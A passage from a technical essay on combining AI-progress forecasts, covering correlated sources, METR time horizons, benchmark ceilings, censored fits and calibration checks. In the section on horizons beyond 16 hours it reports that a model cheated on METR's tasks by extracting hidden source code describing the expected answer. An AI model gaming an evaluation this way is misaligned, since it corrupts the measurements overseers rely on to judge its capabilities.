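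Another approach is to adjust the weights in a logarithmic pool after each resolved forecast, using the algorithm in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022). Over many forecasts, the pool's average score approaches that of the best fixed weights. This is guaranteed only if no expert understates the probability of any outcome by more than a constant factor. A forecast with its upper tail cut off breaks this condition because it gives zero probability to possible dates. A milestone that happens once also provides only one resolved forecast to learn from.

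For distant AI milestones, equal weights are therefore the better starting point. An organiser can still use test questions to find forecasters whose ranges are far too narrow and ask them to reconsider.

### How many independent sources?

Equal weights treat ten studies as ten sources, even if all ten fit curves to the same data. Suppose $n$ forecasts of a number have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is

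$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

Ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent studies. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the count above $1/r$, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, ten studies count as about 5.3.

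The correlation $r$ in this formula is between errors, so two forecasts that agree because both are right don't count as dependent. Nobody can measure a forecast's error before the milestone happens, so an analyst has to estimate $r$ from what the studies share. If half the variance of each study's error comes from a common source, such as faults in one benchmark, and the rest is independent, $r$ is 0.5.

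Shared evidence distorts a combined forecast differently under different pooling rules. The distortion is worst when an analyst multiplies odds as though the evidence were independent. Ten forecasts of 60%, all from a starting probability of 50%, then combine to 98%. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the answer should be 60%. A linear pool averages the forecasts, so ten identical forecasts combine to the same forecast. But if the pool also includes other sources, a view that appears ten times gets ten times the weight of a view that appears once.

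### One measurement programme behind many forecasts

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited how much of the public evidence on AI progress comes from the same sources. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with openly available weights. Costa recorded each release, benchmark result and correction as a dated event with its source. Of the 71 events that report a substantive number, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon measurements and only six from peer-reviewed publications.

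Costa summarises the concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the sources' shares. The index is 0.542 and its inverse is 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources, although the record lists 16. The inverse is close to the 1.8 above only by coincidence, because it measures how unevenly the events are spread across sources, whereas $n_{\text{eff}}$ measures correlated errors.

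The audit probably overstates the concentration somewhat. METR reports two time horizons for each of 26 systems, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%, which would account for all 52 events. Counting each system once lowers METR's share to 58% and raises the effective number of sources to about 2.9. Costa also chose the systems partly to study how computing power relates to capability, and says the audit sample doesn't cover every release, so METR's share of all published evidence could be quite different.

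Only seven of the 62 systems in this record have both an estimate of training computing power and a METR time horizon at the 50% success rate. Anyone who uses the record to predict time horizons from computing power therefore has to rely on the same seven systems. If ten teams each fitted a different curve to them, an error in METR's tasks would affect all ten forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the recent shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which are independent methods. The methods work differently, but survey respondents and traders can read the models' results, and respondents, traders and modellers can all follow the same benchmarks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

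### Grouping related studies

An analyst can reduce double counting by pooling forecasts first within groups of studies that share evidence, and then across the groups. Each study belongs in the group for the evidence that would change its forecast most if it proved wrong, such as a benchmark series, a model of computing power or a survey.

Suppose the ministry learns that A is really ten studies that share one benchmark series and each have A's distribution, while B and C are single studies. It could weight all twelve studies equally, count the ten as 1.8 studies, or treat them as one group.

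| Treatment of the ten studies | Weights on A, B and C | Median (years) | 90% quantile (years) | Beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sources | 83%, 8%, 8% | 5.6 | 19 | 2.5% |
| 1.8 sources ($r = 0.5$) | 48%, 26%, 26% | 8.5 | 77 | 7.8% |
| One group | 33%, 33%, 33% | 11.3 | 100 | 10.0% |

Without grouping, the 90% quantile falls from 100 years to 19 only because one approach is popular. Treating the ten studies as one group makes sense when the approaches are rival accounts of how AI will develop, because the number of papers that use an account is little evidence of whether it is true. Counting them as 1.8 studies makes sense if each also adds some evidence of its own. The correlation is a guess, so the analyst should report the results under both weightings.

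Many forecasts could belong to more than one group. A survey respondent may rely on METR's results as well as on personal experience in a laboratory. In such cases, it helps to repeat the calculation with one group left out at a time. For the ministry, the 90% quantile is 150 years without A, 141 without B and 35 without C. The long tail therefore depends on C, and the ministry should examine C's reasons before relying on that tail or dismissing it.

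### When every source omits the same tail

Weighting cannot add probability to outcomes that every source has excluded. Suppose A, B and C have all been cut at 50 years and renormalised. Each now gives 100% to arrival within 50 years, and so does every weighted average of them. The 90% quantile of a linear pool can never be later than the latest 90% quantile among its sources, which is now C's, at about 40 years, so no choice of weights can produce the 100 years that the complete forecasts gave.

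Performance weights may even favour sources with missing tails. Cutting off a tail narrows a distribution, which usually raises its information score, and near-term test questions can't detect the missing late dates. Adding more studies with the same limit doesn't restore them.

The ministry needs new forecasts to estimate the missing probability. It can ask the forecasters again without the limit, or look for a source whose method doesn't share it. Forecasts built on one benchmark are especially likely to share a limit, because the benchmark's hardest task can set it for all of them.

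## Using benchmark results when the test has reached its ceiling

When an AI system solves nearly all of a benchmark's hardest tasks, an analyst learns that its ability is above some level, but not how far above. A survey form that stops at 50 years censors a date forecast in the same way. Many AI forecasts use METR's time horizons, and by May 2026 the best systems had reached the top of the range METR could measure.

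### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the paper was written, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any system had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

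According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length. The current suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

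Each system attempts each task several times. In a note of March 2026, METR gives the curve that it fits to the results. For a task of length $t$, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

This is the upper tail of a log-logistic distribution, with task lengths in place of waiting times. Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

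For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Together they imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which makes the curve so shallow that it falls only from 50% at 12 hours to 37% at 30 hours. Even the longest tasks therefore give little information about where the curve crosses 50%.

METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise

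$$\sum_t w_t\,\bigl[S_t \ln p(t) + (1-S_t)\ln(1-p(t))\bigr],$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. Apart from the sign and the weights, this is the log loss that Adamczewski recommends for survey answers. Tasks come in families of similar ones, and $w_t$ is one over the square root of the family's size. Twenty similar tasks therefore count as much as 4.5 unrelated ones.

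The confidence interval for the horizon comes from a bootstrap. A program randomly draws task families, with repetition, from the roughly 80 in the suite, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve to this resampled dataset and repeats the procedure many times to see how much the horizon varies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

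The interval is so wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks. The suite METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Repeated attempts do little to narrow the interval, because a system often solves a given task every time or never. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

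If a model's true success rate on 31 tasks is 50%, its observed rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points by chance. With a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, an error of that size shifts the estimated horizon by a factor of roughly 1.8.

### What moves the 12-hour estimate

METR's March note tests how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that another analyst could reasonably make differently.

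| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 | over 2 |
| Use the same slope for every AI system | about 8.4 | about 1.6 |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | about 10 to 11 | little change |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Use private tasks only | 7.2 | about 0.9 |
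| Use private tasks only and correct for errors | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Failures on very easy tasks can greatly lengthen an AI system's estimated time horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the fitting program flattens the whole curve to give these failures a higher probability, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

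METR also tried other success curves. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve with the same slope for every system best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

Errors in task lengths probably push the estimate up as well. METR finds that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. A system that solves a task whose length was overestimated gets too much credit. To measure the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7.6 hours, but METR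 can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Capping task lengths at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. Opus 4.6 still has a horizon of more than ten hours, and the part beyond eight hours is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks that it solved and its predecessor mostly did not. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

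Every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, so a test's ceiling doesn't necessarily make the published estimate too low. The ceiling removes the data that would constrain the upper end of the curve, and errors elsewhere can then make the estimate too high or too low. All the changes leave the estimate inside the published interval, though the last one barely does. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the decisions changed in the table.

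### Horizons beyond 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. It reported the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". This censored value is a better summary than a precise number from the far end of a fitted curve.

In June, cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on whether an analyst counts such attempts as failures, counts them as successes or leaves them out. METR published three estimates, one of which has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work,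 although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

METR has since turned to other tests. In September, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but a suite that also tests judgement measures something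 different, so an analyst can't simply add its results to the old series.

METR's chart also leaves out some leading systems. METR has limited capacity and publishes a horizon only once it has an estimate it considers reliable. Near the ceiling, this policy could exclude the strongest systems, because they are the hardest to measure. If so, an analyst should record their horizons as missing because the systems were too hard to measure, much like simulation runs that never finish.

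### What a ceiling does to a trend

Suppose the best AI systems come out four months apart and have horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, so the horizon doubles every four months. If the suite can't measure anything above 16 hours and the analyst records the last two systems as 16, the base-2 logarithms of the horizons become 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 instead of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A least-squares line through the recorded values rises by half a doubling every four months, so the fitted doubling time is eight months instead of four.

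Dropping the last two systems would give the right answer here because the first three lie exactly on the trend, but real systems scatter around it. Suppose two systems come out at each of four dates, again four months apart, one with half the trend's horizon and one with double. The pairs are 2 and 8 hours, 4 and 16, 8 and 32, and 16 and 64. An analyst who drops the two systems above 16 hours keeps only the weaker one at each of the last two dates, so the trend again looks too slow.

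| Treatment of the two systems above 16 hours | Fitted doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| True horizons known | 4.0 |
| Recorded as 16 hours | 6.2 |
| Dropped | 6.6 |
| Recorded as "more than 16 hours" | 4.8 |

The last row uses a likelihood for censored data, which statisticians call Tobit regression. Let $y_i$ be the base-2 logarithm of system $i$'s horizon, $t_i$ its release date, $a + b\,t$ the trend and $s$ the scatter around it. A measured system contributes the density of its value. A censored one contributes the probability of a value above the limit $c$:

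$$\mathcal{L} = \prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - a - b\,t_i}{s}\right) \times \prod_{\text{censored}} \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + b\,t_i - c}{s}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is its CDF. The analyst picks the $a$, $b$ and $s$ that maximize $\mathcal{L}$, and the doubling time is $1/b$. A trend that passes below 16 hours at the date of a censored system gets a low likelihood, while one that passes far above it gets no penalty. The result is 4.8 months rather than 4 because the example has only eight systems and their scatter doesn't follow a bell curve.

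The correction depends on the assumed shape of the trend. In the five-system example, the last two horizons could be 32 and 64 hours, 17 and 17 if progress had stalled, or several thousand if it had sped up. All of these would give the same data, and the likelihood favours 32 and 64 because the analyst assumed steady doubling. METR found that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but those horizons were all far below 16 hours. It also warns that when an S-shaped curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data can move its plateau almost anywhere. An analyst should repeat the censored fit with a trend that slows down and one that speeds up, and report how far the forecasts differ.

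Even below the ceiling, a doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the human time rises. In the new fit, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch could overstate how fast horizons will grow afterwards.

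One partial remedy is to follow the 80% horizon, which reaches the ceiling later. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview, well inside the suite's range. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of success curve. Whichever horizon analysts use, they should give imprecise estimates less weight in the fit. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

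### Percentage scores

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly, so they can't exceed 100%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer triple with each year's system. If the first system scores 50%, the next four score 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to 2.4, and progress appears to have almost stopped on a chart of the scores, although the odds are still tripling.

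Plotting the logarithm of the odds straightens this curve but magnifies small errors near the top. A rise from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% doubles them. Faulty questions make this worse. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, a perfect system scores about 96%. A rise from 94% to 95% then doubles the odds measured against that maximum, but increases them by only about a fifth if the analyst assumes a maximum of 100%.

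A perfect score has infinite odds, so a fitted trend has to treat it as a censored value. If a system answers all of 100 independent questions correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 97%. The censored likelihood can use 97% as its limit.

### Indices that link benchmarks

When one benchmark nears its maximum, researchers can switch to a harder one, provided they can put both on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with the method that also underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They model the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

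$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Each system has a single ability $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A system scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. Results from systems tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, so newer benchmarks can still give a useful ability estimate for a system that gets nearly everything right on the old ones.

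This raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, and it creates a problem at the other end of the scale. Few systems do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat and scores give little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. An analyst who keeps such an estimate fixed will give too much credit to the first systems that do well. Refitting the model as new scores arrive should reduce the error, but it also changes the index's past values.

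Ho and colleagues convert a model's ability $C$ on their index into a METR time horizon of $e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$ minutes. For GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65, the formula gives about three hours, while METR's own figure is 2 hours 17 minutes. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. However, an error of 0.1 in the index changes the horizon by 45%, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another.

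They also extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. When they wrote, the longest measured horizons were a few hours. The forecast therefore assumes that a trend seen in short horizons will hold for horizons hundreds of times longer.

Costa tested how well METR's original suite and its current one fit together, using seven AI systems that METR measured on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one (5.0 to 6.9 across the interval). An analyst who joins the two series without adjusting could mistake the change of suite for faster progress. The error also grows with the number of doublings. Ten doublings on the old suite could be anywhere from 10.2 to 13.9 on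 the new one, and the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 13.

The relationship between two tests also depends on the scale used for scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two tests was 0.98 in log odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages, so the harder test looked like a constant shift of the easier one only in log odds. But samples this small can't settle the matter, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of one would take about 23 systems for the MMLU tests and 31 for METR's suites.

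Apparent accelerations in an index need similar caution. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations that had none. On Anthropic's own index, METR estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR cautions that it may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

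### Adding a lower bound to a pool

A result such as "at least 16 hours" is not a forecast, because it doesn't specify how probability is spread above 16 hours. An analyst can use it as evidence to update forecasts that do. Suppose a linked index gives a new system's 50% horizon as a lognormal with a median of 20 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.8, and METR's suite then returns "at least 16 hours".

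| Use of the lower bound | Median (hours) | Chance of more than 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 20 | 28% |
| Pooled with equal weight as a forecast of exactly 16 hours | 16 | 14% |
| Taken as certain | 30 | 46% |
| Taken as evidence that may be wrong | 27 | 40% |

Pooling the bound as though it were a forecast of 16 hours halves the chance of a horizon above 32 hours, even though the test ruled out only low values. Treating the bound as certain removes all probability below 16 hours and renormalises the rest, which is legitimate here because a measurement, not the limit of a response form, excluded those values. The last row allows for measurement error by assuming that the suite returns "at least 16 hours" for 90% of systems above that level and 20% of those below it. Some allowance of this kind seems necessary because METR's estimates depend so much on a few tasks and on how cheating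 is treated.

When combining several sources in a linear pool, the analyst should also update their weights, as with A after five years without the milestone, so that a source that had given 16 hours a very low probability gets less weight. The analyst should leave out of this update any source that already took METR's result into account, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

A lower bound on capability gives an upper bound on the date when that level was reached. If Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, the 16-hour milestone had been reached by then. The 100-hour milestone may or may not have been reached, and the analyst has to allow for both.

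### Evidence from outside the test suite

Records of real work can supply some of the information that a saturated benchmark no longer gives. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far from 100%, so they can still rise as agents improve.

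Fitting METR's success curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Both results are rough because the fit uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks in either group.

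Naam uses similar data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates the 80% horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons converted from Epoch AI's index. Part of the gap exists because METR's tasks take its testers longer than they would take someone who already knows the project, possibly ten times longer, as Naam acknowledges. Real tasks are also messier and harder to score. His comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a workplace horizon, but it can't show how Mythos Preview would do on a longer version of METR's own suite.

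The AI Futures Project has a model that forecasts when an AI company will have an "automated coder", a system good enough that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until August 2026, the model relied on METR's horizons to set how capable such a system must be. The forecasters then added two other inputs because, they said, nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also said they disagree about how much the growth of horizons will speed up, and different assumptions lead to very different dates. Longer tasks would help with the second problem but not the first.

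One new input is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version of the method, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

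This avoids a test's ceiling but makes the answer depend on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other estimates unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 would put the automated coder 33 months away, and a value of 4 would put it 13 months away. Infobae reports that METR treated later informal polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

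The other new input is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they think an automated coder would bring in. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results in a linear pool, with most of the weight on uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three by judgement. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the combined forecast was too confident, so he lowered the probability by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and the probability by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. This roughly doubled the probability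 of a date after January 2035.

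## Checking past AI forecasts for missing upper tails

Brendan Halstead widened the combined forecast for an automated coder because it looked too confident to him. Analysts can check for overconfidence in older forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The record for AI is short, and most of it shows people underestimating benchmark scores. Forecasts that lacked an upper tail would produce that pattern, but so would forecasts that were too low overall.

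### Three faults with the same symptom

A forecast can have its centre in the wrong place, a spread that is too narrow, or a tail cut off at a limit. Suppose 20 quantities all follow the same bell curve, and four people forecast them. The first uses the right curve. The second centres it one standard deviation too low. The third centres it correctly but halves the standard deviation. The fourth enters the right curve on a form that cuts off the top 20% and renormalises the rest.

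| Expected number of outcomes out of 20 | Above the median | Above the 95% quantile | Below the 5% quantile | Above the highest value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right curve | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre too low | 16.8 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Spread too narrow | 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Tail cut off | 12 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4 |

All three faulty forecasters get four or five surprises at the top, where they should get one, so the other columns are needed to tell the faults apart. A forecaster whose spread is too narrow also gets surprises at the bottom. One whose centre is too low gets almost none there, and most outcomes land above its median. Only a forecaster with a cut-off tail sees outcomes to which it had given zero probability.

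To use these columns, an analyst needs quantiles at both ends of the forecast and the limits of the form. Many studies publish only medians, which are enough for just the first column.

### Coverage checks

A coverage check compares how often outcomes fall beyond a quantile with how often they should. If a forecaster is calibrated and the 20 questions are independent, the chance that at least four outcomes land above the 95% quantile is

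$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k} = 1.6\%.$$

Four such outcomes are therefore fairly strong evidence that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Fewer than four is weak evidence that the forecasts are well calibrated, because a forecaster whose outcomes exceed the 95% quantile 10% of the time, twice as often as they should, has only a 13% chance of reaching four in 20 questions.

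AI questions are rarely independent, though. Suppose the 20 questions come in five groups of four, and in each group either all four outcomes exceed their 95% quantiles or none do. A calibrated forecaster then has a 23% chance of at least four misses, so four would not be surprising.

### How two scores treat a missing tail

Scoring rules use the whole distribution instead of one quantile. For a date forecast, the logarithmic score uses the density at the actual date, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Krüger uses to defend the linear pool, is

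$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_0^\infty \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2 dx,$$

where $y$ is the actual wait and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ jumps from 0 to 1 there. Lower is better, and the units are years. The next table scores Source C's complete forecast, and the same forecast cut at 50 years and renormalised, for three possible arrival dates.

| Milestone arrives after | Log score, complete | Log score, cut | CRPS, complete | CRPS, cut |
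|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | −4.4 | −3.8 | 22 | 4 |
| 60 years | −5.5 | minus infinity | 21 | 33 |
| 200 years | −7.2 | minus infinity | 96 | 173 |

If the milestone arrives at 20 years, the cut forecast does better under both scores, because renormalising moved its late probability to earlier dates and an arrival at 20 years doesn't penalise the missing tail. If the milestone arrives at 60 years, the logarithmic score gives the cut forecast an infinite penalty, which good predictions elsewhere can't offset, while the CRPS adds about 12 years to its penalty. If C's complete forecast is correct, the average CRPS is 88 for the complete version and 105 for the cut one. Rare, very late arrivals dominate both averages, so a small set of outcomes could easily favour the wrong version.

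The CRPS can be infinite for forecasts with heavier tails. For a Pareto tail with exponent $\alpha$, the integral is finite only if $\alpha$ is above one half. If $\alpha$ is between one half and 1, each outcome gets a finite score, but the expected score is infinite if the forecast is right. If the integral has no upper limit, a forecast that puts any probability on "never" gets an infinite score, the worst possible, whatever date the event happens. This is because its CDF always stays below 1 by at least that probability.

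A finite range avoids this. In an analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the CRPS between 0 and 1. But a forecast then gets the same score whether the event comes just after the range's upper limit or centuries later. An analyst looking for a missing tail should report both scores and list every outcome that had zero probability.

### Why early arrivals dominate the record

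A question about when a milestone will arrive can't be resolved until the milestone arrives. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts forecast 100 independent milestones, and every forecast has the same distribution as B. After ten years, about 34 milestones will have arrived, all before the median date of 15 years. A reviewer who scores only those 34 will conclude that the experts' forecasts were too late every time. After 30 years, about 76 will have arrived, and two thirds of those will still have come before the median date.

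This selection effect also hides missing late dates. Cutting C at 50 years improves its logarithmic score by 0.58 for every milestone that arrives within that time, and those milestones resolve first. The remedy is to score the ones that haven't arrived as well. If $t_i$ is the arrival time of milestone $i$, and $s$ is the time since the forecasts, the total is

$$\sum_{\text{arrived}} \ln f_i(t_i) + \sum_{\text{not arrived}} \ln\bigl(1 - F_i(s)\bigr).$$

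After ten years, the cut version of C scores 0.19 worse than the complete version on each milestone not yet reached. If C is right, 18% of milestones will have been reached by then, and the cut version will score an average of 0.05 worse per milestone. This difference is small, but it correctly favors the complete version.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 AI Impacts survey, anticipated a test like this. It noted that respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years, which would provide evidence about individual experts' reliability. A fair test has to include every milestone or choose milestones by their forecast dates, without looking at which ones arrived.

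Questions about the best score on a fixed date don't have this problem once the date has passed, because they resolve regardless of how fast progress is. Checking them early brings the problem back, because a record score can only rise. An interim check can therefore prove that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high.

### A contest that limited the width of forecasts

The closest case to a test of missing tails is a set of forecasts that began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict four benchmark scores for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were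 far out in the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower than predicted on resistance to adversarial images.

Hypermind let participants enter distributions, but on some questions it limited the standard deviation. This forced the forecasts to be narrow, which affects the tail much as truncation would, even though scores could be anything up to 100%. Eli Lifland, a participant, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the form had allowed a wider distribution. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

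Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, using software that accepted any distribution. The score that AI reached in June 2022 was already around the group's 75% quantile for 2026. The form's limit may explain part of the MMLU miss, but not why Samotsvety's MATH forecast was too low.

Timing also mattered a lot. The best score was about 7% until the day the question resolved, when the 50.3% result came out. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecast needs a long upper tail even if its centre is reasonable.

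*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports better results. Steinhardt had published his own distributions in July 2022. A year later, the MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts and did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution, although Hypermind's narrower forecast for MATH did well. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and a separate 2022 tournament recalled that Hypermind's form had limited how wide forecasts could be the year before, and thought its traders were also less informed. The comparison covers only two questions, and the forecasters differed as well as the form, so it can't show how much the form contributed.

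### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on four AI outcomes:

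| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
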